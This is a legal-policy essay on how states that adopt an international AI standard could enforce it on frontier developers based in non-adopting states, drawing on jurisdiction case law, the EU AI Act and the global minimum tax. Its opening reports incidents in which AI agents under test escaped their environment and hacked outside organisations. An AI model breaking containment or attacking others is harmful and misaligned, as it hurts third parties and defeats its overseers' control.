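# Enforcing International Standards on Frontier AI Developers Based in Non-Adopting States

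## What it means to enforce a standard on a foreign AI developer

An international AI standard binds a company only where a state has written the standard into law and can apply that law to the company. This is difficult when a frontier AI developer, one of the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, has its headquarters, engineers and most of its computers in a state that has not adopted the standard. The state where a developer has its headquarters is its home state, and a home state that has not adopted the standard is a non-adopting state. An adopting state is a state, or a bloc such as the European Union, that has written the standard into its own law. Enforcing the standard on a foreign developer means that an adopting state gets the developer to comply even though its home state has not adopted the standard. The adopting state can fine the developer, shut it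 out of the market, penalise the firms that supply or fund it, or demand reports from it.

An adopting state has two reasons to enforce a standard on a foreign developer, and the first is safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, reported these incidents alongside a remark by Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, that the risks of AI cross borders and that safeguards therefore need international cooperation. All three developers are American, but their agents could have hacked organisations in other countries over a computer network. Because the break-ins happened during testing, a country could be harmed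 even if it had never bought the product.

The other reason is competition. Testing costs money and can delay a release. A developer based in an adopting state has to accept both, while a foreign rival that ignores the standard can charge less or launch sooner in the same market. If that goes on for long, the complying firms will probably ask their government to drop the standard, and they will have a fair argument.

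Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have their headquarters, or in China, home to their strongest foreign competitors, including DeepSeek. Smaller developers are based elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Governments outside the United States and China therefore depend on decisions they have no part in. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and other European users had lost access solely because of an American decision, which Europe had no say in and no way to appeal. The US government could do this because Anthropic is under its jurisdiction, and the Netherlands has no comparable power over the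 company.

### International standards in late 2026

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no binding international standard for frontier AI developers. A fair number of governments have signed several declarations, but the two countries that matter most have not.

The broadest is the call that the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification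 and convene states when AI models cross set levels of capability. The Finnish list has leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. No law makes the testing mandatory. Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the statement creates no agency, testing regime or thresholds, all of which governments would still have to negotiate.

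The text that President Emmanuel Macron's guests agreed in Paris on 9 November goes further in one respect, because developers signed it too. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the version published by the Dutch government, commits developers to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to building in means of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. One sentence that bears directly on enforcement contains a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". It does not specify which nation's authorities count, so France could interpret it as covering French standards and OpenAI as covering American ones.

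The Dutch list has nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave six governments and ten companies on the same day. The absences are clearer than the totals. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The declaration contains no timetable or sanctions, and Libnanews (2026) found none in the French presidency's communiqué either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. A state could cite OpenAI's signature when pressing the company to keep its commitments, but the signature would be of little use in court.

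The US government prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies may choose to give the federal government access to their models before release. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology firms signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump added that his government would not let such regulation happen, according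 to Interfax-Ukraine in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. An adopting state should therefore expect that the United States, home to most leading developers, may oppose a fine on one of them.

The United States and China have reached two understandings on AI, but neither puts a duty on a developer. In September they agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of a serious AI incident before a misunderstanding grows into a security crisis (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operational and that the two sides were still relying on direct contact between senior officials. After Shenzhen, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI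 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants to use it to advance international standards.

The United Nations is still holding meetings and considering proposals on the matter. All its members met in a dedicated session on AI governance for the first time in July 2026, according to the European Union's statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and institutions first and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements, so even quick adoption would not produce a testing rule soon. A year earlier, more than 200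 public figures, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). About a month before that deadline, no such agreement appeared close.

The talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of how quickly states agree on rules for AI. On 21 November, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, although seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. The Los Angeles Times, in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), quoted the physicist Max Tegmark's complaint that this was the fourteenth year of talk. Weapons are a hard case because armies want them, and Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the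 UN*, treats military AI diplomacy as distinct from diplomacy on AI governance in general. A treaty on civilian developers could move faster, though it would also be affected by the sharp division Goldberg describes among governments, above all between richer and poorer ones, over what makes AI dangerous.

Some critics argue that governments should not wait for a global agreement. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, responded to the September call by saying that such an agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the US government to enforce their existing laws, with fines in the billions or prison for executives (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). His point about timing is stronger than his case for such threats, since he may be too confident that they would quickly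 end the conduct he objects to.

The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is the existing law closest to an enforceable international standard. Although it is the law of one bloc, it binds 27 states and applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the Union, and the European Commission can fine developers that break it. A code of practice spells out what the makers of the most capable models should do. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared the code's safety chapter with six US state bills and two voluntary frameworks, and found that the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. However, the text of the Act does not require third-party evaluation, which the September call asked for.

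The comparison also suggests roughly what a future international standard would contain. Four duties appear in all nine documents: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and mitigate the risks they find. Some of the nine are already law in the United States, where California and New York have enacted such duties and Illinois has recently approved a bill, against the wishes of the federal government. A developer in a non-adopting state may therefore already meet part of the standard, and an adopting state has to work out how much before it intervenes.

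### A running example

In this hypothetical example, developer D has its headquarters in a non-adopting state and has worldwide revenue of $40 billion a year. Three states, A, B and C, have adopted an international standard that requires outside testing and incident reports. Together they account for a fifth of D's revenue and $3.2 billion of its annual profit. That profit is split among the three states in proportion to revenue. Following the standard would cost D $0.5 billion a year, excluding any penalties. The profits in the table are calculated before subtracting this cost.

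| Adopting state | Share of D's revenue | Revenue per year | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $4.0bn | $1.60bn |
| B | 6% | $2.4bn | $0.96bn |
| C | 4% | $1.6bn | $0.64bn |
| Together | 20% | $8.0bn | $3.20bn |

Complying would cost D $0.5 billion a year whether one or all three of the states require it, because D would test each model once and submit the same results everywhere. That is 1.25% of D's worldwide revenue, so D's price advantage over a complying rival of the same size would probably be modest, and any head start from skipping the tests might matter more. But it is almost 16% of D's profit in the three states, which is closer to what D's managers would consider when deciding whether these markets are worth the cost of complying. Any penalty has to be weighed against the $0.5 billion a year that D would otherwise save by ignoring the standard.

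### Rules, penalties and backstops

International law distinguishes two powers that people often lump together as "regulating" a company. **Jurisdiction to prescribe** is a state's power to make rules for given persons or conduct. State A uses it when its parliament passes a law requiring D to have outside experts test any model it offers to A's residents. To do this, A needs a **legal hook**, a link between itself and the foreign company, and D's $4 billion of sales in A are the obvious candidate. **Jurisdiction to enforce** is the power to carry out a rule by seizure, search or arrest, and in principle a state has it only on its own territory. A's officials may freeze D's bank account in A, but they need the home state's consent to search D's headquarters.

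Much of the difficulty of enforcing a standard abroad comes from the gap between the power to make rules and the power to enforce them. State A can lawfully write a rule for developer D and still be unable to make D obey it, if D keeps nothing in A that officials can seize and can do without A's customers. The US government had both powers when it acted on Anthropic's models in June.

A **primary penalty** falls on the developer for its own breach, as when A fines D for releasing a model without the test. A **secondary penalty** falls on a third party for dealing with a non-compliant developer. If A fines a cloud company that keeps renting computers to D after A has found D in breach, the cloud company pays a secondary penalty, even though it has never trained a model. Secondary penalties can reach a developer that has no assets in the adopting state, but they also involve firms whose own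 governments may object.

A **backstop** is a rule that applies only when the home state has not done the job itself. For example, State B might require D to pass B's tests only in years when the home state runs none. Under a **reporting backstop**, D must report a serious incident to C only if the home state does not collect and share such reports.

The adopting state has to decide whether the home state's own rules and enforcement are good enough. A finding that they are is called an **equivalence decision**. If D's home state passed a testing law, A could examine the law and how officials apply it, and then accept the home state's test results in place of its own. The decision would be awkward if the home state were the United States, because the binding duties there come from individual states such as California, while the federal framework is voluntary. A would have to decide whether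 a developer's duties under Californian law count when the national government has not adopted the standard.

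## Finding a lawful basis for regulating a foreign developer

Before state A can apply the standard to developer D, it needs a legal basis that its own courts and other governments will accept. Lawyers usually name four such bases. They come from custom, meaning what states regularly do in the belief that the law allows or requires it, and no treaty lists them.

The oldest basis is territory. A state may make rules for whatever happens on its soil, including sales by a foreign company. Nationality allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. This mostly helps D's home state, because a company usually has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated or has its head office. A could still use it against a subsidiary D has set up there. Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home. The protective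 principle covers conduct abroad that threatens the state itself, such as spying or counterfeiting its currency. A could try the protective principle if D's model helped someone attack A's government networks, but states have mostly reserved it for a few grave offences, and skipping a safety test is not comparable to those.

### The Lotus case and its limits

The Lotus case is the classic case on how far a state's jurisdiction extends. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it could act unless a rule forbade it.

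In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's soil unless a rule permits it. But a state applying its laws at home to people and acts abroad has "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by specific prohibitions. The Court also treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, which meant that the officer's negligence had taken effect in Turkey.

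On that reasoning, A could write rules for D with no hook, provided its officials carried them out only in A. Few government lawyers would rely on this today. States reversed the specific result by treaty in 1958, so only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may now prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Governments generally defend laws on conduct abroad by naming one of the recognised bases, and other governments protest when the connection looks weak. In 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice described the Lotus judgment as the high-water mark of laissez-faire in international relations. The American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law requires a "genuine connection" between a state and what it regulates, which matters here because the United States is the government most likely to object. An adopting state would be wise to accept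 the burden that France wanted to put on Turkey and write its hook into the law.

### Why the treaty is not a hook

Even if A, B and C agreed the standard by treaty, the treaty gives them no power over D. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The United States never ratified the Convention, but the rule also protects it as customary international law. D's home state therefore has no duty to pass a testing law, share incident reports or help A gather evidence.

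Article 34 protects states, though, and D is a company. A's statute binds D when D does business in A, just as A's food-safety law binds a foreign cheese exporter. The home state can complain that A has exceeded its jurisdiction or broken trade law, but it gains little by pointing out that it never signed the treaty.

A, B and C also cannot enlarge their powers over D by agreement among themselves. If none of them has a connection to a model that D uses only at home, a treaty between the three does not create one. The treaty can, however, oblige each of them to use the powers it already has, and to rely on the same legal basis, so that D faces one set of conditions in all three markets.

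### The qualified effects test

European competition law has the most developed version of the effects principle. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel, the American chipmaker, €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or nearly all their processors from it, and paying some of them to delay or cancel products that used chips from its rival AMD. Some of the deals, from 2006 and 2007 with the Chinese company Lenovo, concerned chips made and sold outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) for use in computers built in China, according to Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's judgment in Intel* (2017).

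In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Intel argued that the EU could act only against conduct carried out in Europe. Even if effects in Europe were enough to give the EU jurisdiction, it said, nobody could have foreseen that chips delivered in China would have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. It also warned that companies could be punished twice if competition authorities elsewhere claimed jurisdiction over the same conduct.

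The Court rejected these arguments. The EU has jurisdiction if a company implements a practice in Europe or if, under the qualified effects test, the conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. A lower EU court had accepted that test in 1999, but the Court of Justice was now recognising it for the first time (Competition Bulletin, 2017). According to *The Intel judgment and the extraterritorial application of EU competition* (2017), the Court reasoned that a company should not be able to evade European rules easily by acting elsewhere.

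The law firm Linklaters (2017) read the judgment as setting a very low threshold for jurisdiction. The Commission may rely on probable effects and judge a company's strategy as a whole. Intel had argued that the Lenovo deals covered few products and had negligible effects in Europe, but the Court treated them as part of a wider plan to exclude AMD, because a company could otherwise escape jurisdiction by splitting its plan into small pieces. Nils Wahl, the advocate general who advised the Court, had been stricter. According to a College of Europe presentation, he required the harm to competition in Europe to be substantial, immediate and foreseeable, and did not think it enough that many of the laptops were sold there. The Court sent the case back on a different point and the EU courts later annulled the fine, so jurisdiction was one of the few arguments the Commission won.

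The test would transfer to AI safety only in part. Suppose D releases an untested model at home and a criminal there uses it to attack a hospital in A. D would argue that the harm was not immediate, because it depended on the criminal's decision. A could argue more easily than a year ago that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test and hacked another company. A could also adapt the point about strategy and consider the likely effects of D's policy of never testing its models, since the expected harm from any single release may be small. But a competition authority shows that a practice probably harms competition, whereas an AI regulator would often be relying on a small chance of a very large harm. No EU court appears to have decided whether such a harm is foreseeable under the test.

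### Territorial extension

An adopting state can avoid much of this argument by tying its rule to a sale in its territory. In *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014), the legal scholar Joanne Scott distinguished two kinds of law that people tend to call by the same name. An extraterritorial law imposes duties on someone who has no relevant connection with the state's territory. A law that uses **territorial extension** depends on such a connection, for instance a sale, but officials look at conduct abroad to decide whether the company has complied.

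The EU AI Act, for example, can require an American developer to protect servers in Texas because the developer offers its model in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act explains that developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

The distinction can seem merely verbal to the company. D trains one model for the whole world, so a test that A requires before release will probably delay the release everywhere. If D needs A's customers, A's parliament has in practice made rules for laboratories in D's home state, where nobody voted for it. The Dutch state secretary made much the same complaint about the reverse situation in June, when an American order cut off European users.

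The usual reply is that D can avoid A's rules by staying out of A's market, whereas a truly extraterritorial law would apply to it anyway. Governments have long set conditions on how imported goods are made, which is why American inspectors visit medicine factories in India. The EU's highest court also accepted a landing or take-off in Europe as a sufficient link when it upheld emissions charges on international flights. The reply seems legally right, since rules of this kind are common and mostly uncontested, but it is weaker on fairness because leaving a large market is not much of a choice.

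The reply therefore succeeds legally for rules closely tied to the product sold. Requiring a test of the model that A's residents will use easily meets that condition. If A instead made the sale of one model conditional on tests of every other model that D runs at home, the sale would be little more than a pretext, and D's home state would have a much stronger complaint.

### The hooks in the AI Act and the British proposal

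Article 2 of the AI Act sets out the EU's grounds for regulating foreign developers. It distinguishes a model, the trained network, from a system, the product built around it, such as a chatbot. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or for free.

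Article 2(1)(c) separately covers companies outside the Union when people use the output of their AI systems inside it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this provision as covering general-purpose models too, but the provision's wording mentions only systems. The Act's duties on severe risks attach to models, while most of its duties on systems apply only to high-risk uses such as education or the administration of justice. If the provision covers only systems, the Commission could have jurisdiction over D's chatbot but no right to D's safety tests.

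Article 54 requires a developer from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the regulator's questions, so officials have a contact within the Union. But the article does not provide a separate legal basis for regulating D, because it applies only if D places a model on the market.

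*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported on an expert meeting in Oxford about a planned law that Britain has still not enacted. The paper proposed a clause that would bring a foreign developer under the law if its systems might cause "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain. The clause would be a backstop. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

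The British clause is wider than the test in Intel in two ways. It drops the word "immediate", so harm that depends on a criminal's decision could count. It also covers harm that a system could cause, whereas the Court considered the effects that conduct will foreseeably have. The wider test suits rare disasters, but almost any frontier model could cause substantial harm to Britain, so a developer would struggle to know whether the law applied to it. The reliance on foreign regulators is therefore an important limit, and Parliament would do well to put it in the statute.

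The table applies these hooks to four ways in which D might use or distribute a model.

| Case | Placing on the Union market | Output used in the Union | Representative | British effects clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold through an API | Applies | Applies to D's systems | Required | Could apply |
| Withheld from the adopting state | Does not apply if D's exclusion is clear | May apply to D's systems | Not required | Could apply |
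| Used only inside D's labs | Disputed, and needs a link to the Union | Applies only if someone in the Union uses the output | Required only if the model counts as placed on the market | Could apply |
| Open weights on a foreign host | Applies if D offers the download in the Union commercially | May apply to D's systems | Required for the most capable models | Could apply, but D's responsibility is harder to show |

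### A model sold through an API

An application programming interface (API) lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's own servers. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, a developer places a model on the market by first offering it in the Union through an API, a cloud service, a website chatbot or an app. D's model can therefore come under the Act without leaving the home state.

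If D supplies the model to a company outside the Union, and that company builds it into a product that it sells in the Union, the Commission considers the model placed on the market when the product arrives there. D is then responsible, unless it has clearly excluded the Union. The facts resemble those of Lenovo's laptops, but here the Commission relies on the product's arrival and does not have to prove any effect.

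The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not law, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that sells directly to European customers would gain little from challenging them, since the Act's own wording covers it, but the rule on middlemen is more open to challenge.

### A model withheld from the adopting state

A foreign developer can avoid regulation based on market presence by keeping its model out of the Union. The European Commission accepts this if the developer excludes distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company still builds the model into a product for the Union, that company becomes the responsible party instead. It would probably have neither the developer's training records nor enough access to test the model properly, so a careful company would choose another supplier.

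*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists distance from the EU market among the ways to keep to the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. It compares such tactics to those of seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to breed crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

Complete withdrawal is a poor example of this, because people in the Union then go without the product. Partial withdrawal is the more serious problem. D might refuse European customers but still serve a consultancy in its home state that uses the model to write advice for clients in Europe. The output hook exists for such cases, but recital 22, in the Act's explanatory preamble, limits it to output intended for use in the Union.

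A developer that withholds a model also loses profit. If C were the only adopting state, D would lose $0.64 billion in profit by withholding its model there and save $0.5 billion in compliance costs, so it would stay, but by a small margin.

If D does leave A's market, it will no longer undercut complying firms there, so one of A's two reasons for enforcing the standard largely disappears. The safety reason remains, because D's agents could still hack a company in A. Unlike the market hook, the British clause could apply to that danger.

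### A model used only inside the developer's labs

Developers often use their best models internally before selling them, and could choose never to sell them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Matteo Pistillo, who also worked on the British proposal, is most concerned about developers that use internal models to build the next generation. California's frontier AI law expressly covers risks from internal use, but the AI Act does not mention internal use, so Pistillo has to argue from the Act's definitions.

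He begins with systems, which a company puts into service under the Act when it supplies them for its own use in the Union, even without an outside customer. D would probably meet this definition if it gave an internal coding assistant to staff in a Paris office. Those staff could also make D a "deployer" in the Union, which the Act defines as someone who uses a system under its own authority. Even if the system ran only in the home state, D could come under the output hook by sending the system's research results to colleagues in Paris for their use.

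Models are harder to bring under the Act, and they matter more because the duties on severe risks apply to them. Article 2 covers a model only when a company places it on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

One answer is to read "placing on the market" so broadly that it includes use in a developer's own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support because they count certain internal uses as placing on the market. But Pistillo concedes that it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave little difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

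Pistillo prefers an argument from recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. He adds that an internal model is of limited use until the developer connects it to code, tools and computers, which makes it part of a system. Once staff in the Union start to use that system, the model is legally on the market and the duties on models apply. He argues that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weak models but exempt those built on the strongest.

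A developer could respond by citing Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. He argues that a general-purpose model that also helps the legal department is not used solely for research, and that recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He draws the boundary by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, training a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product development.

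Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is used for pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. If a court looked only at purpose, much of a developer's work could count as either scientific or commercial, since a general discovery about learning may end up in the next product.

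Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when internal use begins, so it covers training runs and early experiments but not a finished assistant that hundreds of engineers use every day.

The argument is careful, but it rests heavily on recital 97. Elsewhere in the chapter, Pistillo rejects a reading of recital 109 that would widen the research exemption, because a recital cannot override an article. A developer could raise the same objection to his use of recital 97, though he can reply that it only explains a term in the articles, which EU case law allows. But recital 97 also excludes models that a developer uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The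 Commission and a developer could argue for years over whether building the next model is "essential" to a product. Pistillo himself calls the whole question open.

A foreign developer has a simpler defence, which is to avoid any link to the Union. Every route Pistillo describes needs such a link, whether through staff, output or the market. If D runs the model only in its home state and keeps the results there, the Act does not apply. D could easily arrange this by cutting off its European staff's access.

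The gap is smaller for a model that D plans to sell in the Union later, because the duty to assess and reduce severe risks covers that model's whole life, including development before release. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. D must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, which D may learn before training ends. The gap remains for a model that D never means to offer in the Union, or has not yet decided to offer there.

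An effects clause like the British one would close most of this gap in theory. The July hack came from a test, not a sale, and the clause could cover that kind of event. However, A would first have to know that the model existed, and a right to regulate D does not by itself reveal what D is running in its labs.

### Open weights on a foreign host

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Suppose D posts its weights for free on a website in its home state. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market when someone first uploads it to a public repository for direct download in the Union, and holds the developer, rather than the host, responsible. Free distribution counts if it is part of a commercial activity. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers would probably meet that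 condition, while a hobbyist might not.

Developers of open models can be exempt from some of the Act's duties, including the duty to appoint a representative, unless their models are among the most capable. D's legal position is therefore close to that of a developer that sells through an API. That developer can switch off its API, but D cannot recall weights that people have already copied. If A orders D to withdraw the model, copies will remain on other sites and on private computers.

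D could also use its licence to bar anyone in the Union from using the model. Meta did something similar in 2025, when it withheld the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU. It is unclear whether such a term is a "clear and unequivocal" exclusion if people in Europe can still download the model. If it is, a small European firm that builds the weights into a product becomes responsible for a frontier model it did not train. If it is not, D remains responsible, and a firm that only modifies the model usually takes on no duties as a model developer, because the European Commission sets the threshold for those duties at a third of the computing power D used for the original training.

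An effects clause is hardest to apply to developers of open models. Someone the developer has never met may have removed the model's safeguards before using it, and Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that harm from open models is more difficult to attribute to the original developer. They suggest that Britain offer these developers free evaluations and safety certificates as a reason to cooperate. That could work for a developer that wants business customers to trust its model, but one that does not care about its reputation in Britain would have no reason to accept.

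## Deciding when an adopting state steps in for the home state

Even if State A has a legal basis for regulating developer D, it can let D's home state act first by writing a rule that applies only if the home state fails to act. The home state is better placed to act because its officials can search D's laboratories and records. If A began by demanding its own tests, the home state could fairly complain that A hadn't given it a chance to act.

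A backstop also keeps D from paying several times for one breach, a concern Intel raised when it challenged the European Commission. If A, B, C and the home state each fined D $1.2 billion for releasing the same untested model, D would owe $4.8 billion, almost ten times the yearly cost of complying. A backstop also gives the home state a reason to adopt the standard. Once the home state tests D's models properly, foreign regulators don't intervene, the home state's officials handle D's confidential records, and any fines go to its treasury.

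However, a home state could protect D by passing a testing law and never enforcing it. A therefore needs a way to tell whether the home state has actually enforced its law. Governments have dealt with this problem most fully in tax.

### How the global minimum tax ranks the claims of different states

In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. This global minimum tax is known as Pillar Two because it was the second part of a wider agreement. The governments negotiate in the Inclusive Framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts.

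No government has to adopt the tax. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) restates the agreement, under which governments that adopt the tax follow a common design and all members accept that others may apply it. Members that don't adopt the tax have therefore agreed in advance to let other states tax their companies. No government has made a comparable promise about an AI standard.

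Suppose D books $1 billion of profit in Z, a low-tax country that taxes it at 5%. D pays $50 million there, which is $100 million short of the minimum. (The real calculation also makes an allowance for payroll and tangible assets.) Three taxes can make up the difference, in a fixed order:

1. Z may collect the $100 million itself through a **domestic top-up tax**.
2. If Z does not, D's home state may collect it from D's parent company under the **income inclusion rule**. If the home state does not, a country where D has an intermediate holding company may do so.
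3. If none of them acts, other countries where D operates may collect it from D's local subsidiaries under the **undertaxed profits rule**, or UTPR.

*How pillar two survived political shock* (Majorana, 2026) describes the domestic tax as the preferred route because it stops other countries from taxing profits made in Z. The UTPR is the backstop and, unlike the income inclusion rule, also covers profits in the home state itself. If tax credits cut D's rate at home to 10%, A, B and C could collect the missing 5%.

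Several countries may apply the UTPR to the same company, so the OECD's 2021 model rules contain a formula for dividing the money. Half of the weight goes to employees and half to tangible assets such as buildings and machines:

A's share = ½ × (D's employees in A ÷ D's employees in all UTPR states) + ½ × (D's tangible assets in A ÷ D's tangible assets in all UTPR states)

In the example, D has a sales office in each adopting state and a large data centre in C.

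| State | D's employees | D's tangible assets | Share | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | $200m | 40% | $40m |
| B | 300 | $200m | 25% | $25m |
| C | 100 | $600m | 35% | $35m |
| Together | 1,000 | $1,000m | 100% | $100m |

D sells less in C than in B, but C receives more because the data centre is there. If C abolished its UTPR, the formula would count only A and B, which would collect about $58 million and $42 million. D would still owe $100 million, so it would gain nothing by persuading C to drop out.

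### The dispute over taxing profits earned elsewhere

A collects its $40 million from D's subsidiary in A, but the amount depends on profits in Z that the subsidiary neither earned nor owns. Whether A may do this is the main legal dispute about the UTPR. *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (Cui 2024), by a law professor at the University of British Columbia, separates two readings that both sides tend to conflate.

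On one reading, A is only taxing its own subsidiary more heavily. The model rules fit this reading, because A collects the money by refusing deductions the subsidiary could otherwise claim. At a 25% tax rate, A would refuse $160 million of deductions to collect $40 million. On the other reading, A is taxing the profit in Z. Critics object that a parent company at least owns its subsidiaries' profits, while a sister company in A has no claim on profits in Z. Defenders reply that taxes on parent companies were once controversial too, and that international practice already lets a country tax worldwide profits when it hosts little more than a holding company. The American tax lawyer Michael Schler called the difference between owning a company and belonging to the same group "rather subtle".

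Cui thinks that difference matters. A tax claim by the parent company's country usually involves two competing countries, both of which gain from the investment. If every country where a company operates could tax the company's profits everywhere else, many countries would be competing for the same money. But he does not think the narrower reading settles the matter. A would still be penalising a choice that Z made about its own taxes, without having to show that the choice harmed A. He asks whether, if that is lawful, A may also penalise countries for failing to tax wealth or for subsidising fossil fuels.

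American business groups, including the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, challenged Belgium's version of the UTPR, and in July 2025 the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the question to the EU's highest court (Bloomberg Tax, *US Business Challenge to Global Tax Sent to EU High Court*, 2025). The challengers rely on the right to property, the freedom to conduct a business, equal treatment and the principle that a state taxes within its own territory (Loyens & Loeff, *Belgian Constitutional Court asks preliminary questions to CJEU on validity of UTPR*). Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, expected a ruling by the end of 2026. A group of law professors told the court that the challengers had suffered no relevant harm and that their objections were political (RegFollower, a tax news service).

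An AI backstop would have a stronger legal position if A applied it only to models that D offers in A. An untested model on sale in A may harm people there, whereas a low tax rate in Z does A little direct harm. The backstop would resemble the UTPR much more closely, and be harder to defend, if A penalised D's subsidiary for a model that D uses only in its home state.

### Whether the backstop gives states a reason to adopt

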